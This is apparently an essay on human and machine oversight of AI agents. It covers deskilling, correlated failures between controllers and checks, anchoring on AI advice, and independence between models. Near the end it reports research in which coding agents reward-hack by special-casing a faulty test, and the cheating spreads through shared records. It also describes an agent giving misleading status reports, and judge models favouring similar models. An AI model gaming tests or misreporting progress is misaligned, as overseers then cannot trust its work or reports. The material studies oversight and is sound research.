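Designers can plan only for situations they think of. EDPS describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The car's training data contained too few examples of such unusual obstacles and lighting.

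Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make the difficulty worse. People use agents because they can work out how to do a task without step-by-step instructions. This also means that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, and testing long sequences thoroughly costs more than most companies can afford. They conclude that people must assess agents while the agents are running.

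Ghanem has a good reply, because an envelope lists what a machine may do, so the person who sets it doesn't have to predict how the machine will fail. If the pharmacy's machine has no access to the customer database, it can't delete the database, however it malfunctions. But the person who sets the envelope must still judge correctly what is reversible. The pharmacy can lift a 30-minute block, but it can't undo the harm to a customer who needed urgent medicine during that time. Individually harmless actions can also add up to harm, so a sensible envelope limits the total number of blocks as well as the length of each.

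A mistake made at the design stage also affects far more people than one operator's mistake. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise a whole year group's grades based on their schools' past results. EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. One teacher's bad predictions would have harmed only a few classes. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. However, critics can find and challenge a single written rule much more easily than thousands of private judgments, provided that the rule is published and somebody outside the design team has the power to change it.

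### Supervisors who no longer do the work

People who set limits and watch for failures need to know what good work looks like, and most of them learned it by doing the work. Bainbridge warned that operators of automated plants would lose this skill. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

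Budzyń and colleagues published a study of the effect in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design and results. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine practice. They counted only those performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

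The study measured something that matters to patients, but it did not randomise anyone. The season, a change in the mix of patients between the two periods, or some other trend may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

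| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After its removal, neither group's results differed significantly from before, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, but the confidence interval ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest loss remains possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. If doctors who have used AI mainly become worse at spotting small adenomas, that measure would miss a decline that the Polish study could detect.

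The two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of working with AI makes endoscopists worse. They also understate the problem for Santoro and Ghanem's position, because these doctors were still performing colonoscopies and the AI only pointed things out to them. A supervisor who sets a machine's limits and never handles a case gets much less practice.

### Keeping supervisors capable

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", weakening attention and critical judgment as well as skill. They add that this could affect later models, because developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and may train on it. If tired users approve plans because they are fluent and confident, training favours plans that are easy to skim, and later users have even less reason to look closely. Poor supervision during use can therefore mislead the designers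 on whom the upstream approach depends.

The proposed remedies cover both software design and the organisation of work. Developers should sometimes have users record their own view before the agent shows its recommendation, and should require explicit verification before a consequential step. They should group related actions for review together and use automatic checks for properties that need no judgment. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. They can also plant known errors in an agent's output and give a reviewer a rest or retraining if she misses them. The reviewer should not benefit when the output passes, and her employer should drop productivity targets that penalise careful reading.

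Mitchell and colleagues also want specifications of what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. These specifications closely resemble Ghanem's envelope. The main difference is that Mitchell and colleagues expect people to keep following an agent's work as it happens, while Santoro wants them to stop second-guessing individual decisions under fire.

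Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, often through many steps at a speed the person can't match. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but the Norwegian trial gives some support to the view that the effects on skill are modest. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations of what an agent is doing will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help but point out that users rarely study them in detail, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

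The paper reviews existing research and does not test its proposed remedies together. Some have obvious drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. Measuring how long a reviewer spends on each decision is workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows about it can leave the page open without reading it.

Unaided practice can also harm the people the system serves. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI than before they had it, so a hospital that made them practise without it would probably miss some. Doctors could do some of the practice on recorded examinations, without that risk to patients. Ghanem wants organisations to schedule unaided practice as a safety measure and to test supervisors regularly on planted faults. An organisation that does neither will not know whether its supervisors can still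 recognise a failure until a real one occurs.

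## Whether people catch what the machine misses

Two careful reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same things. The formula behind Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio explains why.

### Hard cases and the covariance

Ghanem takes the formula from Eckhardt and Lee, who studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let X be a case that comes up in real use, such as a command that an agent might propose. Let b(X) be the probability that the controller gets that case wrong, and t(X) the probability that the check misses the error if there is one. Assume that on any given case the two failures are separate rolls of the dice. The chance that an error escapes on that case is then b(X) × t(X), and averaging over all cases gives

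P(escape) = E[b(X) × t(X)] = E[b(X)] × E[t(X)] + Cov(b(X), t(X))

E[ ] means the average over cases, weighted by how often each one comes up. So E[b(X)] is the controller's error rate, E[t(X)] is the check's average miss rate, and their product is what the escape rate would be if the two failed independently. The last term, the covariance, is by definition the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the second step only rearranges the first. The covariance is positive when the check tends to miss more often in cases where the controller is more likely to err, and negative when it tends to miss less often in those cases.

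Suppose four-fifths of an agent's commands are easy to judge and one-fifth are hard. The agent errs on 1% of the easy ones and 11% of the hard ones, or 3% overall. If testers planted bad commands in the same four-to-one ratio, the developer would miss 20% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. If her misses were independent of the agent's errors, 0.9% of commands would be both wrong and approved. The figure is instead 1.7%, because most of the agent's errors are on hard commands, where she misses more. The covariance is the difference, 0.8 percentage points, and the coincident-failure ratio is about 1.9. She therefore misses 57% of the agent's own errors, compared with 30% of the planted ones.

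Nobody in this example has influenced anybody. A shared sense of what is difficult is enough to make the covariance positive, as a short argument shows. Pick two cases at random, X and X′. If difficulty raises both failure rates, the harder case has the higher b and the higher t, so the product

(b(X) − b(X′)) × (t(X) − t(X′))

is never negative. Its average is exactly twice the covariance, which therefore can't be negative either. The covariance is zero only in special cases, for example if the check is equally likely to miss an error on every case. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in practice when they tested 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence allows. Hiring a second human reviewer to back up the first runs into this problem too.

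Ghanem expects a person and a language model to share fewer blind spots than two models would, because they learn from different material in different ways. Researchers can alter an image so that image classifiers nearly always misread it, but the changes affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less than they affect classifiers. Attackers who disguise malware to fool a classifier have to keep the malware's harmful functions, which a human analyst may find. These examples show that people and machines can fail differently, but they are poor evidence about ordinary mistakes because the attacks target the machine's weaknesses. Ghanem therefore treats the independence of any particular person and machine as something to measure.

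### The 116 commands the classifier missed

In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, each of 1,053 testers faced one dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same command, so the formula can be applied to the classifier and the tester as a pair. Anthropic published five of the counts below, and the other four follow by subtraction. Anthropic did not calculate a ratio, so the arithmetic below is not its own.

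| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 commands would have been missed by both (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053). The actual number was 110, a ratio of about 1.1. A ratio this close to 1 is weak evidence of independence, because the testers approved so many dangerous commands that it would have been only 1.16 even if they had approved all 116 that the classifier missed.

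The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of the ones it missed. If the 1,053 trials were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the testers saw variants of only a few commands. Fatigue lowered the testers' catch rate as sessions went on, but it can't explain the correlation between their catches and the classifier's, because the classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

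Adding the person therefore cut the misses from 116 to 110. Shared blind spots explain part of this result, but inattention mattered more in this study. Fully independent testers with the same overall catch rate would have stopped about 16 of the 116, leaving 100, while independent testers who caught half of all dangerous commands would have left 58.

Attentive reviewers could show the opposite pattern. Suppose testers had stopped 90% of the commands that the classifier blocked, plus the same six of those it missed. Their overall catch rate would be a respectable 81%, but they and the classifier together would still have missed 110 commands. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' catch rate could not tell that they were adding almost nothing to the classifier.

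The testers were not reviewing their own systems, so they lacked what a developer would know, such as which of her work was unsaved. Anthropic has since narrowed that advantage a little by showing the classifier which files have changed before a command that could discard unsaved work. That information doesn't show whether the developer still wants the changes.

The study also covered only one type of task, and the 110 commands that got past both may have been subtler than the rest. That would make the result an ordinary example of Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases rather than evidence of a deeper resemblance between people and classifiers, though a missed command would do the same damage either way.

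### Reading the answer first

The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, so any correlation between their errors and the classifier's came from the commands and the testers themselves. When a person reads the machine's answer before forming her own view, her chance of missing an error also depends on that answer, which is a further source of correlation.

Suppose a reviewer adopts the machine's answer outright in a fraction *a* of cases and otherwise judges as she would alone. When the machine is wrong, her chance of missing the error is

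a + (1 − a) × t(X)

If a reviewer would miss 30% of the machine's errors on her own but adopts half of its answers without checking them, she misses 65% of its errors, and she can miss them even in easy cases. If she adopts every answer, she misses every error, however good her own judgment is.

Radiologists can lose a great deal of accuracy this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In the simple model above, this means that inexperienced readers adopted the suggestion outright about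 75% of the time and very experienced readers about 45%. The AI was simulated, with a deliberately high error rate, so these percentages should not be applied directly to a hospital.

Experience helped these readers, but it doesn't always help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also describes an experiment in which estate agents valuing a house relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it. Experienced people's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to whether a machine swayed them.

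A machine can also influence people without making them more accurate. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of radiologists on its own. When radiologists saw its assessments, they moved their own towards them, which made their judgments less independent but did not change their average accuracy.

People do little better at catching errors on the questions where a machine most needs help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. People who saw its leading suggestions adopted one 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Seeing the suggestions raised their accuracy where the AI was right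 and made no meaningful difference where it was wrong.

According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, having the machine show its confidence or explain its reasoning often fails to help people judge when to rely on it, and can make them rely on it too much, especially when the model is confidently wrong. The explanation is also the machine's output, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can be persuasive.

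A reviewer can lose her independence even without seeing the machine's verdict, if the machine supplies the evidence she checks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the code. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) describes a workshop for users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which gave an answer citing outdated sources. The users conscientiously checked that the answer had sources but not whether those sources were up to date.

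### Forty heart sounds

If the trouble comes from seeing the machine's answer first, an employer could have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested one on 48 people who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 23% were experienced doctors.

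Each participant judged 40 recordings with advice from an AI whose answers the researchers had edited. The instructions listed its accuracy as 96%, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half answered and rated their confidence before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer.

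Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the second group's unaided first answers, which did not decline significantly. So in every block, people and the AI together did worse than one of them did alone. In the later blocks, the second group's first answers were often right, but some people then abandoned them.

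Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who had judged first got 52% right, which is about chance, compared with 65% for those who had seen the advice first. This difference of 12.5 points is too uncertain to show that judging first does harm. Individual results varied so much that its standard error is about 7 points, and it rests on ten recordings per person.

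Few people noticed the malfunction. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the machine. Participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell early, although the accuracy of those answers did not. Their trust in the AI fell slowly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The advertised 96% accuracy may have encouraged people to assume that any disagreement with the AI was their own mistake.

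The trial has several weaknesses. The AI's reliability fell in the same order for everyone, and much faster than it usually would in practice. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched sound and pictures, so the researchers can't separate their effects. Participants also had no patient to examine. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, nevertheless doubts that a credit officer or junior lawyer approving fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That seems right about attention, but a credit officer can often look up a payment record, while the trial's participants had little beyond their ears and eyes to check the AI's advice against.

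### Experts and a coin flip

Every heart sound had a correct answer, but much expert work involves choices with several defensible answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment.

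Each practitioner used Claude Code for about an hour to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end its advisory programme. The analysis involved four decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) explains that one was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and another was whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent could use only honest arguments, and the practitioners did not know it had been assigned a side.

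They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favoured on the four decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A separate coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, possibly because the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation.

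When the participants explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager reading these explanations would have taken them as evidence of independent judgment.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), KIberblick's German account of the study, makes the 86% less surprising. It reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant did in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. More worryingly, when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they gave up their own view 60% of the time, like the people who judged heart sounds first.

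The study shows that an expert's approval may not be an independent judgment. If the agent prefers a method because of a mistaken assumption about the farms, an expert who has adopted its reasoning is unlikely to find the mistake. The study does not show that experts accept errors, because both options were defensible.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that in the same study 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. All 50 participants in the coin-flip experiment had the agent, so this comparison was not part of that randomisation. If it is even roughly right, taking the agent away to restore the experts' independence would make serious flaws much more common and the work slower.

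The researchers told the agent to take sides, which most users would not do. They used one task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The management scholar Nicolai Foss, whose essay Heil summarises, warns against treating 86% as the rate at which experts generally defer to agents.

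But agents have preferences even without instructions. In 123 simulated runs where it was not assigned a side, the agent chose the same combination of options 91% of the time. Foss concludes that if experts in three departments each approve an investment using the same agent, the company may have only one evaluation behind the three approvals.

### Ways to keep judgment independent

Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people form a judgment before seeing the machine's answer reduced their overreliance on it. He also cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. Participants in the heart-sound trial made a first judgment and worked with an AI whose reliability changed, but they still made errors by following it.

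The measure may be part of the explanation. People who rely less on a machine also reject some of its good advice, so reducing overreliance does not guarantee better accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who formed their opinion before seeing the AI's were also no more accurate than those who saw the AI's first.

What people know about the machine probably also matters. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants checked more when warned that the system made errors, whereas those in the heart-sound trial were told at the start that the system was 96% accurate. Varying reliability can make people more attentive only if they find out about the failures. The procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe did not include telling participants whether their answers were correct, so those who disagreed with the AI could not learn which of them was right.

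The most important difference may be whether the first answer is kept. In the heart-sound trial, participants could revise their first answer after seeing the AI's advice, and the revised answer counted. A hospital could instead keep both answers and send disagreements to another doctor. In the trial's last block, the AI was wrong every time, and more than half of the first answers were correct and so disagreed with it. A hospital that counted these disagreements would have had good reason to investigate, even though few participants noticed the malfunction.

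This arrangement requires one doctor's full effort on every case, and a second doctor's time whenever the first disagrees with the machine. That is feasible for reading scans, but not for approving hundreds of shell commands. It also doesn't help when the first doctor and the machine make the same mistake, so the hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's model remain.

Another approach is to hide the machine's verdict from the person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites a 2026 experiment in which raters who saw the model's evidence but not its conclusion avoided the overreliance that showing the conclusion caused. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, questions were divided into parts, and people answered some of the parts without seeing the model's answers. These people did not show the same tendency to do well only where the AI was right.

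An agent's records often already contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record had contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent, told to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person who looked at the message log would probably have seen the problem at once, but someone who read only the agent's status reports would have thought the colleague was slow to reply.

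The AI model that annotated these runs knew they had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to find. Successful runs may also contain plenty of apparent contradictions, each of which would waste a reviewer's time. The Microsoft studies also found that people miss errors in long records. But the errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through, so a reviewer who looked at the raw messages halfway through would often have had time to stop the run.

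Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that when a decision has no right answer, agents should argue the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. KIberblick advises users to write down their inclination before they prompt the agent, and to record which alternatives they considered. The study did not test these measures. Most participants who had taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed, so writing down an inclination seems unlikely to be enough unless somebody else compares it with the final choice.

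Neely and Ghanem would both test reviewers on planted errors. Neely would also set thresholds beyond which the machine has to defer. The evidence that planting errors improves vigilance is indirect and comes mainly from research on varying reliability. Planting errors clearly works as a measurement, since Anthropic used it on its testers.

Planted errors alone can't show whether a reviewer is independent of the machine, however. The developer in the earlier example missed 30% of planted errors but 57% of the agent's own, so a test that used only planted errors would have overstated how well she catches the agent's. Her employer also needs to test her on the agent's own errors. At an error rate of 3%, a thousand commands would contain about 30 of them, enough to tell 57% from 30% with reasonable confidence. Those 30 are hard to find, because the ones she and the agent both missed will look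 like successes until somebody investigates.

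## Whether other machines can supply the independence

The formula for escaped errors is the same whether the check is an engineer or a second program. Fewer errors get through when the check fails on different cases from the controller. This raises a serious objection to keeping a human in the loop for her independence, because the argument proves only that the loop needs an independent check, and a machine might be one. A machine would not get bored after fifty prompts, and it could review every command. Ghanem accepts part of this objection, naming other AI models, conventional analysis tools and formal proofs as possible sources of independent judgment.

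Whether a given machine is independent enough is a matter for measurement, and software engineers have been measuring it since the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs and forty-eight more

Engineers hoped to get independence from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the majority fails on about three in a million. Some systems used two versions and a simpler rule. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways around Gothenburg turned the signals red when two programs disagreed.

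Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

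Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

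Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. Of those, 27 also passed the million tests that followed. The rest again failed together on more tests than would be expected if their failures were independent, 429 rather than 115. Using different languages did not prevent this. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

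Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that covers them, and far larger when the points are almost in a line.

Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the comparison overstates the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the mean for a single program would have been only 173. About a third of the groups still failed, on average some 416 times each, which is roughly as often as a typical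 faulty program fails alone. Voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program but not the mistake that several shared. The entrance test would probably have missed that mistake too, since a fault that appears 419 times in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in 200 tests.

### Mixing models

Testing programs on a single problem with one notorious trap might exaggerate how alike they are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 contest-style problems, twelve models and five languages to compare the improvement from majority voting with the improvement that independent failures would have produced.

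Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of what independent errors would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the percentages fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made hardly any difference. An organisation that wants its programs to make different mistakes should therefore use different models, and not expect much from rewording its prompts.

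The best mixture, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while the best single model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98. This counts against voting, in which weaker programs can overrule a stronger one. It counts less against a second program that can only stop the first, like the one on the Swedish railways. Such a program can be worse than the controller and still be valuable, for the same reason that a developer can. It raises an alarm even when both programs are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. It also raises a false alarm whenever it alone is wrong.

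Programs that fail in different ways can also share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 of them failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. A count of joint failures would make those programs look more independent than they were.

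### Whether better models fail more alike

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the reverse. Their measure builds on a simple way of correcting agreement for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

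Two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They compared each of 130 models with models of about the same accuracy from other developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

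They also had nine models grade other models' written answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after a correction for accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more capable model from another family as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the more capable one 51%.

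The two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues counted programs failing the same test, and the weaker models wrote programs that shared elementary faults, such as running too slowly on large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where capable models may all choose the same plausible wrong option. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a third study, of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options and equally attractive wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was highest among the largest and most accurate models.

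Results for particular models vary too much to assume a trend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among models that did worse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some of the correlation between the models is unavoidable, since an event nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

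Correlations between pairs can also hide the cases that matter most. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted the questions that every one of them got wrong. There were 17 among 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen's explanation is that a few questions defeat every model at once. Let π be the share of such questions, and let α be the chance that a model errs on any other question, independently of the rest. All of m models are then wrong with probability

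π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

If π is 5% and α is 10%, two models fail together on 6.0% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding models soon makes the second term negligible but leaves the first at 5%.

Seventeen questions is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a joint failure. But Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where all 18 models he tried failed on 5 of 63 hard problems. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, all the models failed on ten of them. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group usually picks the right one by chance. An agent deciding which command to run has no such list, so multiple-choice tests probably make groups of models look safer than they are.

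### Accuracy or independence

Buying the check from another company is the obvious way to make it more independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much that achieves, using 15 models with downloadable weights. Each model assessed true and false claims, and the researchers counted how often both members of a pair accepted a false one. If the two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

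P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The second term is the covariance from Eckhardt and Lee's model in another form. Suppose the controller accepts 10% of false claims. If a check accepts 20% of them, with a correlation of 0.1 between its errors and the controller's, both accept 3.2%. If a check accepts 5%, with a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%. Fewer false claims get past the second check, even though it is much less independent.

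Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with real models. They used two methods to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With the first method, choosing the pair from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a buyer who chooses a check by its family is focusing on the less important of the two terms.

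This helps to explain why Anthropic's classifier did so much better than the testers in the permission-prompt study, although the same company makes the agent it checks. The testers caught so few of the dangerous commands that even complete independence from the agent could not have made them the better check. But researchers had planted those commands, and the classifier did worse on a small set of real cases. It may share some of the agent's blind spots, though other differences between the two tests could also explain the result.

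Adding more judges does not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading AI judges that provided about as much information as two independent votes. An average correlation of 0.44 between the judges would produce this result under the usual formula for correlated votes.

### Cheating that spreads

Two agents that start out independent can lose their independence by working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and every correct program failed it. The instructions required agents to report any task they could not complete and prohibited tricks such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

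When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

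In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents whose submissions it reviewed. A model can evidently recognise a forbidden trick in another agent's code even if it would use the trick itself, so a reviewer built on the same model can still be useful. However, the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where agents could learn the method from them. Of the 172 agents that then read them, 59 cheated anyway.

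The timing of an honest teammate's warning also mattered. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

All 17 experiments involved programming, and most used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a buyer can't rely on a model's brand. People also copy accepted rule-breaking, but a company that measures two agents' independence while they are kept apart, and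 then gives them a shared record, no longer has the independence it measured.

### Checks that do not learn

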